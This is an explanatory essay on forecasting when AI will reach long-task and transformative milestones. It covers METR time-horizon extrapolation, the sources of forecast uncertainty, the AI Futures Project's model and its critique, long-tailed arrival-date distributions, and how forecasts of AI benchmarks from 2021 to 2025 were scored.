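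AI systems may also be speeding up the research that produces their successors. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a METR investigation of Anthropic in November 2026 found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution. If the 89-day doubling time halved, a one-year task would be 327 days away instead of 654, and the interval for the speedup would put it 218 to 503 days away. But this evidence comes from one company, which redacted parts of the report. Higher spending may also explain much of the gain, and any speedup that comes from spending lasts only while spending keeps growing.

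### What counts as completing the task

Half the time is a low standard for work that matters. In METR's model, the horizon at 80% success is

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

where β is the steepness of the system's success curve. For Opus 4.6 this gives about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. Asking for 80% success therefore adds 3.4 doublings, or 440 days at the 131-day rate, assuming that both horizons grow equally fast. METR does find that the two trends are very similar. The 80% figure is shakier, though, because reasonable alternative curves raise it by up to 100%.

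The target length matters in the same way. Raising the target from a month to a year adds 3.6 doublings, which take 469 days at the middle rate. Cutting it from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings and brings the forecast forward by 140, 207 or 311 days, depending on the rate. By changing the target, a forecaster can move the date by most of a year without learning anything new about AI.

The required success rate and the target are no longer uncertain once a question states them. They still often cause false disagreement, since two people who agree on all the data can give dates years apart if one means "sometimes completes a month-long task" and the other means "reliably does a year's work". They remain uncertain when the forecaster cares about something else, such as the automation of AI research, and has to guess which horizon corresponds to it.

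### From tests to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, while most jobs are messier. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result. The people whose completion times METR uses to measure task length also start without knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task in the suite might take an experienced insider far less time.

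Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using figures OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of AI. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from general benchmark scores are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure. With a doubling time of 131 days, gaps of that size delay the date by 660 and 701 days, respectively.

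Part of this gap comes from whose working time is used to measure the tasks. Naam notes that a specialist might finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer, so a tenfold gap could arise even if AI did equally well in both settings. The messiness of the work would then account for the remaining factor of three or four. His benchmark figures are extrapolations, and the tasks researchers hand to an AI are not a random sample of their work.

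A constant gap delays the forecast by a fixed amount. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If so, the doubling time is longer for real work, and the delay grows with the target. Four months of data from one company is too little to estimate a new rate. A plausible cause of a growing gap is that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of the evaluations useful.

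The finding about Anthropic points the other way, since AI can apparently speed up research well before it can reliably finish long projects alone. The gap therefore matters a lot for forecasting when a company could hand a year-long project to AI, and less for forecasting when AI will begin to change the pace of research.

### Outside events

The formula assumes that companies keep training better systems at the usual pace. A six-month pause in training would delay any forecast date after it by about six months. A shortage of chips or electricity would slow progress while it lasted. If doublings took twice as long for a year, the date would slip by six months. A surge of investment could shorten D and bring the date forward.

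An unlikely stoppage barely changes the central forecast. If there is a 10% chance of a one-year halt, the average date moves 36 days later and the median moves less. But if the halt happens, the forecast is a year too early. Past trends give little help in estimating the chance of such a halt because they include no comparable one.

### Which layer contributes most

The table compares the layers by varying one at a time around the middle case, with a 12-hour start and a 131-day doubling time. It treats the listed possibilities as equally likely, except for measurement, where it converts the 95% interval into a standard deviation. It leaves out the success rate and the target because the question fixes them, and outside events because any probability for them would be a guess. The variances add because the layers are independent.

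| Layer | Possibilities | Standard deviation, one-month task | Share of variance | Standard deviation, one-year task | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 5.3 to 66 hours | 121 days | 12% | 121 days | 6% |
| Fitted rate | 88.6, 130.8 or 196.5 days | 169 days | 23% | 328 days | 41% |
| Bend in the trend | Each doubling takes 10% less time, the same or 10% more | 57 days | 3% | 258 days | 25% |
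| Tests to real work | No gap, 10 times or 33 times | 274 days | 62% | 274 days | 28% |

The gap between tests and real work is the largest source of uncertainty in the one-month forecast, while the fitted rate is the largest in the one-year forecast. An error in the starting point shifts the forecast date by the same number of days however far away the target is, but an error in the rate is repeated at every doubling, so the shift grows with the distance. A bend in the trend shifts the date even more.

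A forecaster who allowed only for measurement error would give a spread about a quarter as wide as the full one for the one-year task. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, his 90% interval would contain the true date about 30% of the time. Allowing for uncertainty in the fitted rate as well would raise that to 74%. His actual coverage would probably be lower, because a gap between tests and real work can only delay the date, so his interval would also be centred too early.

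The shares depend on which possibilities are chosen. Someone who thinks tenfold is the largest plausible gap would get a smaller share for real work. The layers may also be linked. If horizons have grown quickly since 2024 because reinforcement learning suits checkable tasks, then a fast rate on tests and a wide gap to real work go together, and their effects on the date partly cancel out.

### The AI Futures Project's model

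The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built a much more elaborate version of this calculation for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence. The model forecasts when there will be a "superhuman coder", a system that could do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

The simpler of its two methods starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and extends it to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, set that target at ten years of work, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. Each gave about 40% probability to an exponential trend, with a doubling time of around 4.5 months, and about 40% to a faster one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The model then adds a few months for the system to become cheap and fast, and shortens the whole timeline to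 account for AI's growing help with research. Repeating the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs produces a distribution of dates.

The authors preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It first estimates when AI will match the best people on a set of machine-learning tasks. It then extends the time horizon from there to a lower target and adds further delays for abilities the tests leave out, such as handling large codebases.

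Later in 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's code and published a long critique, mainly of the faster-than-exponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (r = 0.9), infinitely many doublings take only 45 months (4.5 / 0.1). The time horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whatever its starting value.

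The starting value therefore hardly matters on this curve. Going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's target takes 29 months, and going from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, takes 45 months. At a constant doubling time, the lower start would have added more than 13 years. When a reader ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

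The curve also reduces the effect of disagreement over the target. The two forecasters' targets differ by a factor of 80, a gap that takes 28 months to cross at a constant doubling time but less than 8 months on the curve. A forecaster can thus be very unsure about the start and the target and still get a narrow range of dates, because the shape of the curve largely determines them.

That makes r one of the most important numbers in the model, but the original version gave it no uncertainty. Ignoring the adjustment for AI's help with research, Lifland's target would take 51 months if each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, 37 months at 10%, and 28 months at 15%. The historical data can't settle the matter. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's figures and got almost equally good fits, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months'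 work.

He also found that the model applied the research speed-up to every run, so even its "exponential" trend was faster than exponential. When run backwards, the model implied that progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI was 3% to 30%. In the second method, the simulation used dates entered by the forecasters instead of the curve fitted to the machine-learning benchmark.

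Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors, accepted several of the corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They denied that the errors overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland also defended the model's complexity, arguing that leaving out an important factor amounts to assuming it has no effect. He first wrote that the critique would not change his overall median much, then amended this to say it plausibly could.

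His revised model treated r as uncertain and pushed his dates back by about two years, to a median of 2030 under the preferred method. titotal thought that most of his own objections still stood, and that nobody had justified the new model's roughly 90% chance that growth would become faster than exponential at some point.

The reply is fair on complexity, and a model can be useful before anyone can validate it. But adding factors doesn't make a forecast wide enough if one of the most influential numbers stays fixed. titotal's critique is also stronger against the model's narrow range of outcomes than against its claim that progress is speeding up. The METR investigation of Anthropic is some evidence that progress has sped up, although it doesn't support a curve that reaches infinity on a set date.

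### Splitting the variance of economic forecasts

A 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) applies a similar breakdown to forecasts of AI's economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then forecast economic outcomes overall and under each scenario.

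The researchers pooled the forecasts and split the total variance into four parts, treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario. For the economists and AI specialists together, the shares were:

| Source of variance | US GDP growth, 2030 | US GDP growth, 2050 | US labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty within a scenario | 79% | 69% | 45% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about the outcome within a scenario | 16% | 26% | 52% |
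| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Learning how fast AI will progress would thus remove only about 5% of the variance in these experts' growth forecasts for 2030. Most of their uncertainty was about how the economy will do at a given pace of AI progress. For labour force participation in 2050, the largest part of the variance came from disagreement about how AI progress would affect work. This disagreement made up 62% of the variance among the AI specialists alone, compared with 25% among the superforecasters.

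The scenario share is small because the median expert gave rapid progress a 10% chance and expected growth of 3.5% in 2030 if it happened, compared with 2.5% overall. A 10% chance of a one-point difference contributes a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 1², or 0.09, out of a total of about 2.25.

These shares describe the experts' stated uncertainty, which may be too small or attributed to the wrong sources. If rapid progress would really raise growth by ten points and its probability stayed at 10%, the same calculation would give a scenario variance of 9, and uncertainty about the pace of AI would make up about 80% of the total.

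## Why distributions over arrival dates have a long late tail

Even when a forecaster's uncertainty about the speed of AI progress is symmetric, the range of arrival dates can extend further on the late side than on the early side. Suppose AI has to double its time horizon ten more times to reach some threshold. At two doublings a year, this takes five years. At three a year it takes 3.3 years, which is 1.7 years sooner, but at one a year it takes ten, which is five years later.

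The formula behind this is

T = d / v

where T is the wait, d is the distance left in doublings, and v is the speed in doublings per year. If speeds of one, two and three are equally likely, the average wait is 6.1 years, although the average speed would get there in five.

Uncertainty about the distance can widen the range of dates a lot, but it does not skew them in this way. At two doublings a year, eight doublings take four years and twelve take six, each one year from the five years that ten would take. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo wonders whether an 80% time horizon of one month would be enough for the milestones he forecasts, or whether AI would need one of 100 years. Those targets are about ten doublings apart.

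### How slow progress could be

The wait is longer than t years only if the speed is below d/t:

P(T > t) = P(v < d/t)

When t is large, d/t is close to zero, so the far end of the late tail depends entirely on how much probability the forecaster gives to very low speeds. If the probability density at zero speed is some positive number f(0), then for long waits

P(T > t) ≈ f(0) × d / t

This is a power-law tail with an exponent of 1, so the mean wait is infinite.

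For example, suppose the speed is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to four doublings a year. With ten doublings to go, the chance of waiting longer than t years is 2.5/t, for any t above 2.5. The median wait is five years, but there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 25 years.

A lognormal speed gives a thinner tail. Because log T = log d − log v, the wait is lognormal if the speed is. All its moments, including the mean and variance, are finite. The table compares the uniform speed with a lognormal one that has the same median wait and the same 10% chance of a wait beyond 25 years.

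| Chance of waiting longer than | Uniform speed | Lognormal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50% | 50% |
| 10 years | 25% | 29% |
| 25 years | 10% | 10% |
| 50 years | 5% | 3.3% |
| 100 years | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| 250 years | 1% | 0.09% |
| Mean wait | Infinite | 11 years |

The two forecasts give similar probabilities of arrival within 50 years, but the lognormal has a mean of 11 years and the uniform-speed forecast has no finite mean. The lognormal also gives a 10% chance of arrival within a year, while the uniform-speed forecast gives no chance of arrival before 2.5 years.

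Data on AI progress can't settle which late tail is right, because recent progress has been fast and gives little evidence about the chance of near-zero speeds. The tail is also sensitive to small changes in what the forecaster assumes about that chance. If the probability density of speeds falls to zero in proportion to the speed, the tail shrinks as 1/t² and the mean arrival time is finite. If the forecaster is certain of some minimum speed, there is a latest possible arrival date.

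The calculation also assumes that AI progress keeps the same speed for the whole wait. Suppose instead that the speed changes every ten years, with each new speed again anywhere from zero to four and unrelated to the last. The chance of waiting more than 20 years then drops from 12.5% to 3.1%, and the chance of waiting more than 50 years from 5% to about 1 in 120,000. So a forecaster who gives a lot of probability to very late dates needs a reason to expect slow progress to stay slow.

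### What stretches each end

AI that speeds up AI research makes early arrival more likely. If the speed-up depends only on how far AI has advanced, and the forecaster knows its size at each stage, every possible wait shortens by the same proportion. A wait of 25 years might become 12.5, and a wait of five might become 2.5. The distribution moves earlier but stays just as lopsided.

Uncertainty about the speed-up does change the shape of the distribution. Suppose, in the uniform-speed example, that AI's help is equally likely to halve the wait or make no difference. The chance of arrival within 2.5 years rises from zero to 25%, while the chance of a wait beyond 25 years only falls from 10% to 7.5%.

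Other changes in speed depend on the date. The AI Futures Project expects that limits on chip production, investment, recruitment or energy may slow growth in the resources that go into AI. Such a slowdown delays AI only in futures where it hasn't already arrived. If every speed halves after year five, the median in the example stays at five years, but a 10-year wait becomes 15 years and a 25-year wait becomes 45.

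A long late tail can make a forecaster less certain as evidence comes in. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow the forecast. The group replied that it should on average, but that signs of slower progress might widen it, because the uncertainty gets "smeared out over more years in the right tail".

Progress might also stop altogether, for example if governments banned further development or AI turned out to need an idea that nobody has. Kokotajlo thought two abilities were especially plausible candidates for what AI is missing: learning continually from experience, and learning from as little data as people do. He added that both might be only a few years away and that automating AI research might not require either.

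Even a small chance that AI never reaches the threshold can move the late bound a long way. If that chance is 5% and the uniform-speed model holds otherwise, the median wait rises only from 5 to 5.3 years, but the wait with a 10% chance of being exceeded rises from 25 to 47.5 years. If the chance of never reaching the threshold is 10% or more, that bound is no longer finite, and any nonzero chance makes the mean wait infinite.

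Some published forecasts leave out part of this risk. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, gives dates that assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. They say they had not been clear about this before, and that some of them had already been leaving out government intervention. A reader who wants the overall chance that AI will arrive by a given date has to account for that possible intervention. Halstead gives an 80% chance that AI will fully automate coding by January 2035. If there were a 10% chance of a ban that began before coding was fully automated and lasted past that date, the overall chance would be 72%.

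The group's model gave nearly 90%, which Halstead lowered to 80%. He thought the model's figure was too confident, partly because he expected unknown factors to cause delays.

### Two published distributions

In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-author of *Probing the Improbable*, describes two full distributions, Kokotajlo's and his own. As Ord summarises it, Kokotajlo's has a 10% chance of arrival within one year, a median of four years, and a 10% chance of a wait of more than 25 years. Ord's has a median of 2038, about 12 years away, and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

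Kokotajlo and Ord are forecasting different things. Kokotajlo's date is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's is for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had goals its makers didn't intend. AI could match top experts some time before it changed the pace of technology, so the different definitions may explain part of the eight-year gap between the medians.

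A lognormal makes a simple prediction about the late end of each forecast. It is symmetric on a scale of ratios, so the late bound of an 80% interval is as many times the median as the median is times the early bound:

late bound = median² / early bound

Kokotajlo's and Ord's medians are each four times their early bounds, so the predicted late bounds are 16 years for Kokotajlo and 48 years for Ord. Both gave later bounds than predicted. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for AI that can fully automate an AI company's coding follows the same pattern. He gave a 10% probability by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

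| | Early bound | Median | Late bound a lognormal predicts | Late bound stated | Chance a lognormal gives to waits beyond the stated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 1 year | 4 years | 16 years | 25 years | 4.5% |
| Ord | 3 years | 12 years | 48 years | 100 years | 2.5% |
| Lifland | 1.5 years | 6.5 years | 28 years | 59 years | 2.7% |

The result for Kokotajlo is sensitive to rounding in Ord's figures. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) puts Kokotajlo's median at December 2030, nearly five years after he gave it. A lognormal with a five-year median and a one-year early bound has a late bound of 25 years, which is what Ord reports. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had also put the chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050 at only about 6%. The results for Ord and Lifland are less sensitive, because a lognormal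 would reach their stated bounds only if Ord's median were about 17 years and Lifland's more than nine.

The risk that progress stops could account for the difference. If Ord's lognormal is right except for an 8% chance that transformative AI never arrives, 10% of the probability lies beyond 100 years. Roughly the same chance would explain Lifland's bound. Neither man says he built his forecast this way, but Lifland did adjust his late end by hand, moving the 90% point from his model's 2062 to 2085. He also moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

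Kokotajlo's dates have changed since. By August he gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this milestone would probably come in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They changed their minds after METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance for 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

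### Mode, median and mean

In a lopsided distribution, the most likely year, the median and the mean can be many years apart. The most likely year, or mode, is where the distribution peaks. For a lognormal with median m, where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait,

mode = m × e^(−s²)

mean = m × e^(s²/2)

The lognormal that fits Ord's median and early bound has an s of about 1.08. Its mode is 3.7 years, its median is 12 and its mean is 21.5. The chance that AI has arrived by each of these points is 14%, 50% and 71%. Ord's actual mean would be later, because a 10% chance of waiting more than 100 years adds at least ten years to it.

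Kokotajlo's distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Someone who hears "2028 is the most likely year" could easily take it as a prediction that AI will arrive by 2028. The median is better, but it also doesn't show how wide the distribution is. Ord points out that most people would hear "four years" as something like "three to five years".

Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but there is a 65% chance that AI will arrive in some other term or not at all.

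The *AI 2027* scenario shows how a named year can mislead. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when he and his colleagues began drafting it, but had moved to 2028 by the time they published it in April 2025. Lifland's median was 2031. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four futures in five would be slower. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that he and his co-authors had tried to describe what they thought most likely, and that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode.

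The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared the old most likely year, 2027, with newer dates based on medians, and reported the difference as a delay. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 to December 2030, between April 2025 and January 2026. But measuring the delay from 2027 adds a year that doesn't reflect any change in his forecast.

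### Why the remaining wait can grow

With a long late tail, the expected remaining wait can get longer as years pass without arrival. In the uniform-speed example, the median wait at the start is five years. If AI still hasn't reached the threshold after ten years, the speed must have been below one doubling a year, and the median remaining wait is then ten years.

| Years without arrival | Median remaining wait, uniform speed | Median remaining wait, lognormal speed | Mean remaining wait, lognormal speed |
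|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 5 years | 11 years |
| 5 | 5 years | 6.7 years | 14.7 years |
| 10 | 10 years | 8.9 years | 18.7 years |
| 20 | 20 years | 12.7 years | 25.7 years |

If the speed is uniformly distributed, then once five years have passed, the median remaining wait always equals the time already waited. The AI Futures Project uses a similar rule of thumb, guessing that a trend will last about as long again as it already has.

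Each year that passes without AI arriving rules out some of the faster possibilities, and those that remain are slower on average. If the distribution has a long late tail, the expected remaining wait can therefore grow, even though waiting does not itself delay AI. If the forecast were instead a normal distribution centred on five years with a standard deviation of one, the expected remaining wait would shrink every year.

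The table also assumes that the forecaster learns nothing except that AI hasn't arrived. Someone who sees the time horizon double every few months learns the speed directly and sees the distance shrink. The remaining wait is most likely to grow when there is no good measure of progress, or when people doubt that the measure tracks what they care about.

Kokotajlo's estimates of the remaining wait have both shrunk and grown. In 2018 his median for AGI was around 2070, about 50 years off, though the AI Futures Project had to infer this from another forecast he made. By December 2022 it was 2027, about four and a half years off. Three years later it was December 2030, about five years off, so the remaining wait had grown slightly. He attributed an earlier part of this change mainly to a colleague's modelling. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then shortened the wait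 again, moving his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

### Soon, and probably later

"It could be soon" and "it will probably be later" can both describe the same distribution. Ord gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. That is high enough for a government to prepare for, but it leaves an 80% chance that the preparations will be early. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over dates comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. Those who expect AI to matter enormously talk about the next few years because an early arrival would have large consequences, while more cautious people talk about the later years, when arrival is more likely.

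He says, more specifically, that AI could transform the world within a few years, but that this is more likely to take 10 to 20 years than just a few. Both claims match his own forecast, since the lognormal fitted to it gives about a 25% chance of arrival between 10 and 20 years from now and a 10% chance within three.

The second claim does not hold for Kokotajlo's distribution. He gave a 28% chance of arrival by January 2029 and only a 24% chance of arrival after January 2037. So some of the disagreement is real, and asking each person for the chance of arrival by two or three fixed dates would show how much.

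People who agree on the distribution can still disagree about which part of it to plan for. One reader of the *Broad Timelines* essay on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted that the range should be wide but argued that most people should concentrate on early dates. On this view, work aimed at an early arrival does more good because those futures are riskier and a world that has changed less is easier to plan for.

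## Forecasts scored between 2021 and 2025

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but well over a hundred shorter-range questions about AI have closed. Results usually exceeded the forecasts on language model benchmarks and tended to fall below them on computing hardware and the number of research papers. The best evidence that forecasters' ranges were too narrow comes from a small set of numerical questions on which some results were surprisingly high and others surprisingly low.

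Most of these forecasts predate GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. They show how well people forecast AI at that time, but today's forecasters have had several more years of results to learn from.

### Four benchmarks in June 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests video recognition, and the CIFAR-10 question was about accuracy on images altered to fool the system.

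The forecasters gave full distributions, so the contest tested both the centre and the width of their forecasts. These were the results for the first year:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

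The forecasters had expected MATH scores to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so the 2022 result nearly matched their forecast for 2025. Steinhardt had thought the 2025 forecast surprisingly high when he first saw it. Progress on altered images, a measure of robustness, was the only result below its forecast.

Two misses out of four are weaker evidence of overconfidence here than they would be if the questions were independent. MATH and MMLU both test language models, so one year of unusually fast progress in those models could raise both scores above the forecasts.

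The MATH result also depended on an accident of timing. Google researchers published the 50.3% score, from their model Minerva, on June 30, the day the question closed. If they had published a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, below the forecast of 12.7%. Hypermind might then have had only one miss, and people might have taken the contest as a sign that AI was improving slowly at mathematics.

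The timing was luck, but the forecast was still too narrow. The best score on a benchmark changes only when someone publishes a better one, so it can stay flat for a year and then jump. A good forecast for MATH would have put a lot of probability near 7% and some much higher. A similar jump had already happened on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

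Hypermind's software may have made the ranges narrower than the forecasters wanted, because it capped the standard deviation they could enter. Eli Lifland, a contestant who later worked on *AI 2027*, complained about the cap in his notes on MMLU. He later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the result without such limits. For MATH he hadn't reached the cap, and he was about 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile if he could have entered a distribution of any shape.

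The pay was also low. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for all four years and 60 to 70 participants, so the average forecaster earned about $20 per question. Lifland missed badly on two questions and still finished in the top half of the 2022 contest, 70th out of 146, according to *personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*.

Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, using software that allowed any distribution. They gave about a 75% chance that the best score in 2026 would be lower than the one Minerva went on to reach in 2022. Better pay and more flexible software did not prevent the surprise.

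### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of the best scores on two language benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, as of June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution. The best MMLU score, which GPT-4 set, was 86.4%, at the 66th percentile. The Metaculus community's forecasts from the same day were similar but a little higher, and he judged them slightly better than his own.

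Hypermind's forecasters had until August 14, almost a month longer than Steinhardt, and could read what he had published. Their MATH range was narrower than his and still contained the result. The MMLU result, however, was far above their whole distribution. Steinhardt had said publicly that their July median of 72.5% looked too low, since combining the strengths of two existing systems would already give 74.2%.

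Steinhardt scored six Hypermind forecasts over the two years. Three missed, all on language benchmarks that improved faster than expected. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss three or more out of six about 1.6% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that the forecasts were poorly calibrated, even allowing for links between the questions, but it doesn't show whether their central estimates were too low or their ranges were too narrow.

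The good results for Metaculus and Steinhardt are weaker evidence. A calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals would contain both of two results 81% of the time, but intervals that contain only half of all results would still contain both 25% of the time. Steinhardt also graded his own forecasts, though he had published them and his reasoning in advance.

That reasoning shows how a range can be wide enough even when the forecaster overlooks something. Steinhardt listed ways the MATH score could improve, such as better prompts and more training on mathematics, and estimated how much each might add. He could easily imagine a combined gain of 14 points, but the actual gain was 19. He had forgotten that new models would be trained on more data as well as being larger, and that a new system might lack some advantage of the old one. His range was wide enough to cover these mistakes, and one lesson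 he drew was to allow for "other" causes.

The Metaculus community kept updating its forecasts and ended up too high on MATH. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the last forecast for June 2023 had a median of 76.3%, and the middle half of its distribution, from 70.7% to 79.5%, lay just above the result. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* gives a middle half of 85.6% to 87.9% for MMLU, which contained the result of 86.4%. A calibrated forecaster would expect half of all results to fall outside the middle half, as one of these two did.

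### Four AI outcomes in a larger tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022 to find out whether people who disagreed about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war could persuade each other. The participants were 169 superforecasters and subject experts. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

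By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that later happened. The QuALITY benchmark tests whether a system understands long passages of text.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
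| Best score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each percentage is the probability that a group gave in 2022 to a single outcome, not the share of forecasters who were right. The 9.7% is also not the chance the superforecasters gave to all four outcomes happening together. For the three benchmarks, the percentage is presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the one AI reached, since any one exact score has almost no probability. For the olympiad, it is presumably the chance that AI would reach gold by 2025.

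On that reading, the forecasts' medians look worse than the widths of their intervals. The superforecasters gave more than 5% to each of the three benchmark scores, so their 90% intervals would have contained all three and missed only the olympiad result. The experts' intervals would have contained all four outcomes. But in all four cases, progress was faster than both groups' median forecasts. That would happen only one time in 16 if the medians were right and the questions were independent.

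Multiplying the four probabilities measures how surprising the results were as a set. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get a product as small as the superforecasters' 0.8% of the time and one as small as the experts' 13% of the time. Better language models helped with all four, so they weren't independent and the true figures should be higher. The superforecasters still seem to have underestimated AI progress, while the experts' results could plausibly be bad luck.

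These are also group forecasts, which can be much better than the members' own. Individual participants may have given far narrower ranges.

The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were worse than their later ones. Early in the tournament, their 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%, apparently because many of them had not taken Minerva's result into account. The best score passed 55% by June 2023. The superforecasters raised their forecasts a lot in later rounds, and the 9.3% in the table includes those increases.

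After the first Hypermind contest, Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters, though none had registered predictions. He changed his mind when the experts in this tournament did better than the generalists on AI. He suggested that experts take more care when making formal forecasts, with a small reward for accuracy, than in the casual conversations he had based his suspicion on.

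### Climate forecasts and simple trend lines

The same tournament shows that its participants did not underestimate technology in general. They were too optimistic about two climate technologies:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, per year | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

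In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts better on AI and worse on climate technology. The AI experts may have known more about their field, but the same results could come from experts being more hopeful about the technology they work on. Four AI outcomes and two climate outcomes are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

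Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

The comparison covers all the questions, including many about unlikely events that didn't happen and quantities that continued to change slowly. The simple rules do very well on those, so the overall result does not show that a trend line beats experts at forecasting AI. But a no-change forecast for MATH in August 2021 would have been 6.9%, more than 43 points below the result ten months later.

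The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of risks this century. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament therefore doesn't show that better forecasters are more or less worried about AI than other participants.

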